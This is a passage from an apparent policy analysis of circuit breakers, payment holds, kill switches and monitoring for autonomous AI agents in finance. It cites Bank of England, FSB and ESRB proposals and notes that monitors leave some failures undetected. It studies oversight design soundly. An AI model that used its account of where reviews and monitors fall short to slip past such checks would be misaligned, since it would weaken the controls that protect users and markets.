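The theorem doesn't apply where a review can come before the action, as it can with most purchases. The model's decision to buy and the payment are separate steps, and the provider's software controls the time between them. A hold before payment can sometimes save money that an alert after payment would come too late to save. If a ten-minute hold let reviewers catch 80% of the disasters in the calculation, the yearly rate would fall to 0.4% and the ten-year chance to about 4%. Nagaraj and Lee might reasonably call a compulsory hold a form of prevention, since somebody has to build it in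 before anything goes wrong. In that case, the practical disagreement is small.

The effectiveness of a hold depends on the review that follows it. Users often know no more than their agents, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action. Automated reviewers may miss the same errors as the agents. Nagaraj and Lee's model includes a similar limit, a share of failures that remains undetected no matter how many monitors are used.

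One policy recommendation is to limit dependence on any one foundation model before problems occur. Kohli disputes this for market-wide selling and would target the synchronised rules instead. Kohli's results are consistent with the recommendation when the flaw is inside a single model.

### What financial authorities propose

Financial authorities have gone furthest in discussing circuit breakers for AI agents, partly because they already run them for markets, but they have mostly raised the idea as a question. In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to explore this question in simulated markets. Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous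 AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Breeden also asked in the speech whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems in case prevention fails, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do. For personal agents, the equivalent would be a way to rebook a flight or pay a bill when the agent is unavailable. This would also reduce the harm done when a circuit breaker pauses agents, because people could still act for themselves.

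The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, puts more weight on controls inside firms. It calls for strong limits on what agents can access, monitoring of what they do, and rigorous testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The committee cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of one provider's failure disrupting many firms. From March 2027, financial firms will have to report more about their dependence on outside suppliers, which should help regulators find shared weak points before they fail. The committee says it aims to contain and recover from disruption, which it doesn't expect to eliminate.

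According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that agents working exactly as intended could speed up movements of deposits and investments. Barr gave a similar warning in the United States. The committee judged that firms so far make only limited use of agents in important financial functions. In a survey by the Bank and the UK's financial conduct regulator, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. Access controls and testing won't do much about a synchronised response by agents that work as intended, because there is no faulty agent to find.

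The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consulted in June on 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. They cover how firms govern AI and manage each stage of its development and use. The FSB describes them as a menu that firms could apply, so they aren't binding. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, including for agents.

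The Board reasons that responsible adoption by firms reduces risk to the financial system, which is probably true of risk from carelessness, such as releasing an untested update. But Wagner's banks became more likely to fail together even as each became safer, and a firm that follows all 12 practices may still not know that its rivals' agents are about to do the same thing as its own.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list "enhancing circuit breakers" among several possible changes to financial regulation. They wrote the report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They are concerned that AI makes reactions faster and, when many firms use similar models, more alike. They also suggest adjusting the capital and cash that firms must hold, labelling financial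 products that use AI, and making AI providers bear some of the losses they cause. They say all these proposals need further analysis.

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that financial supervisors have no authority over the main developers of AI. Supervisors can regulate how a bank uses an agent, and exchanges can halt trading in a share regardless of who placed the orders, but neither could require Meta and OpenAI to pause a million flight changes.
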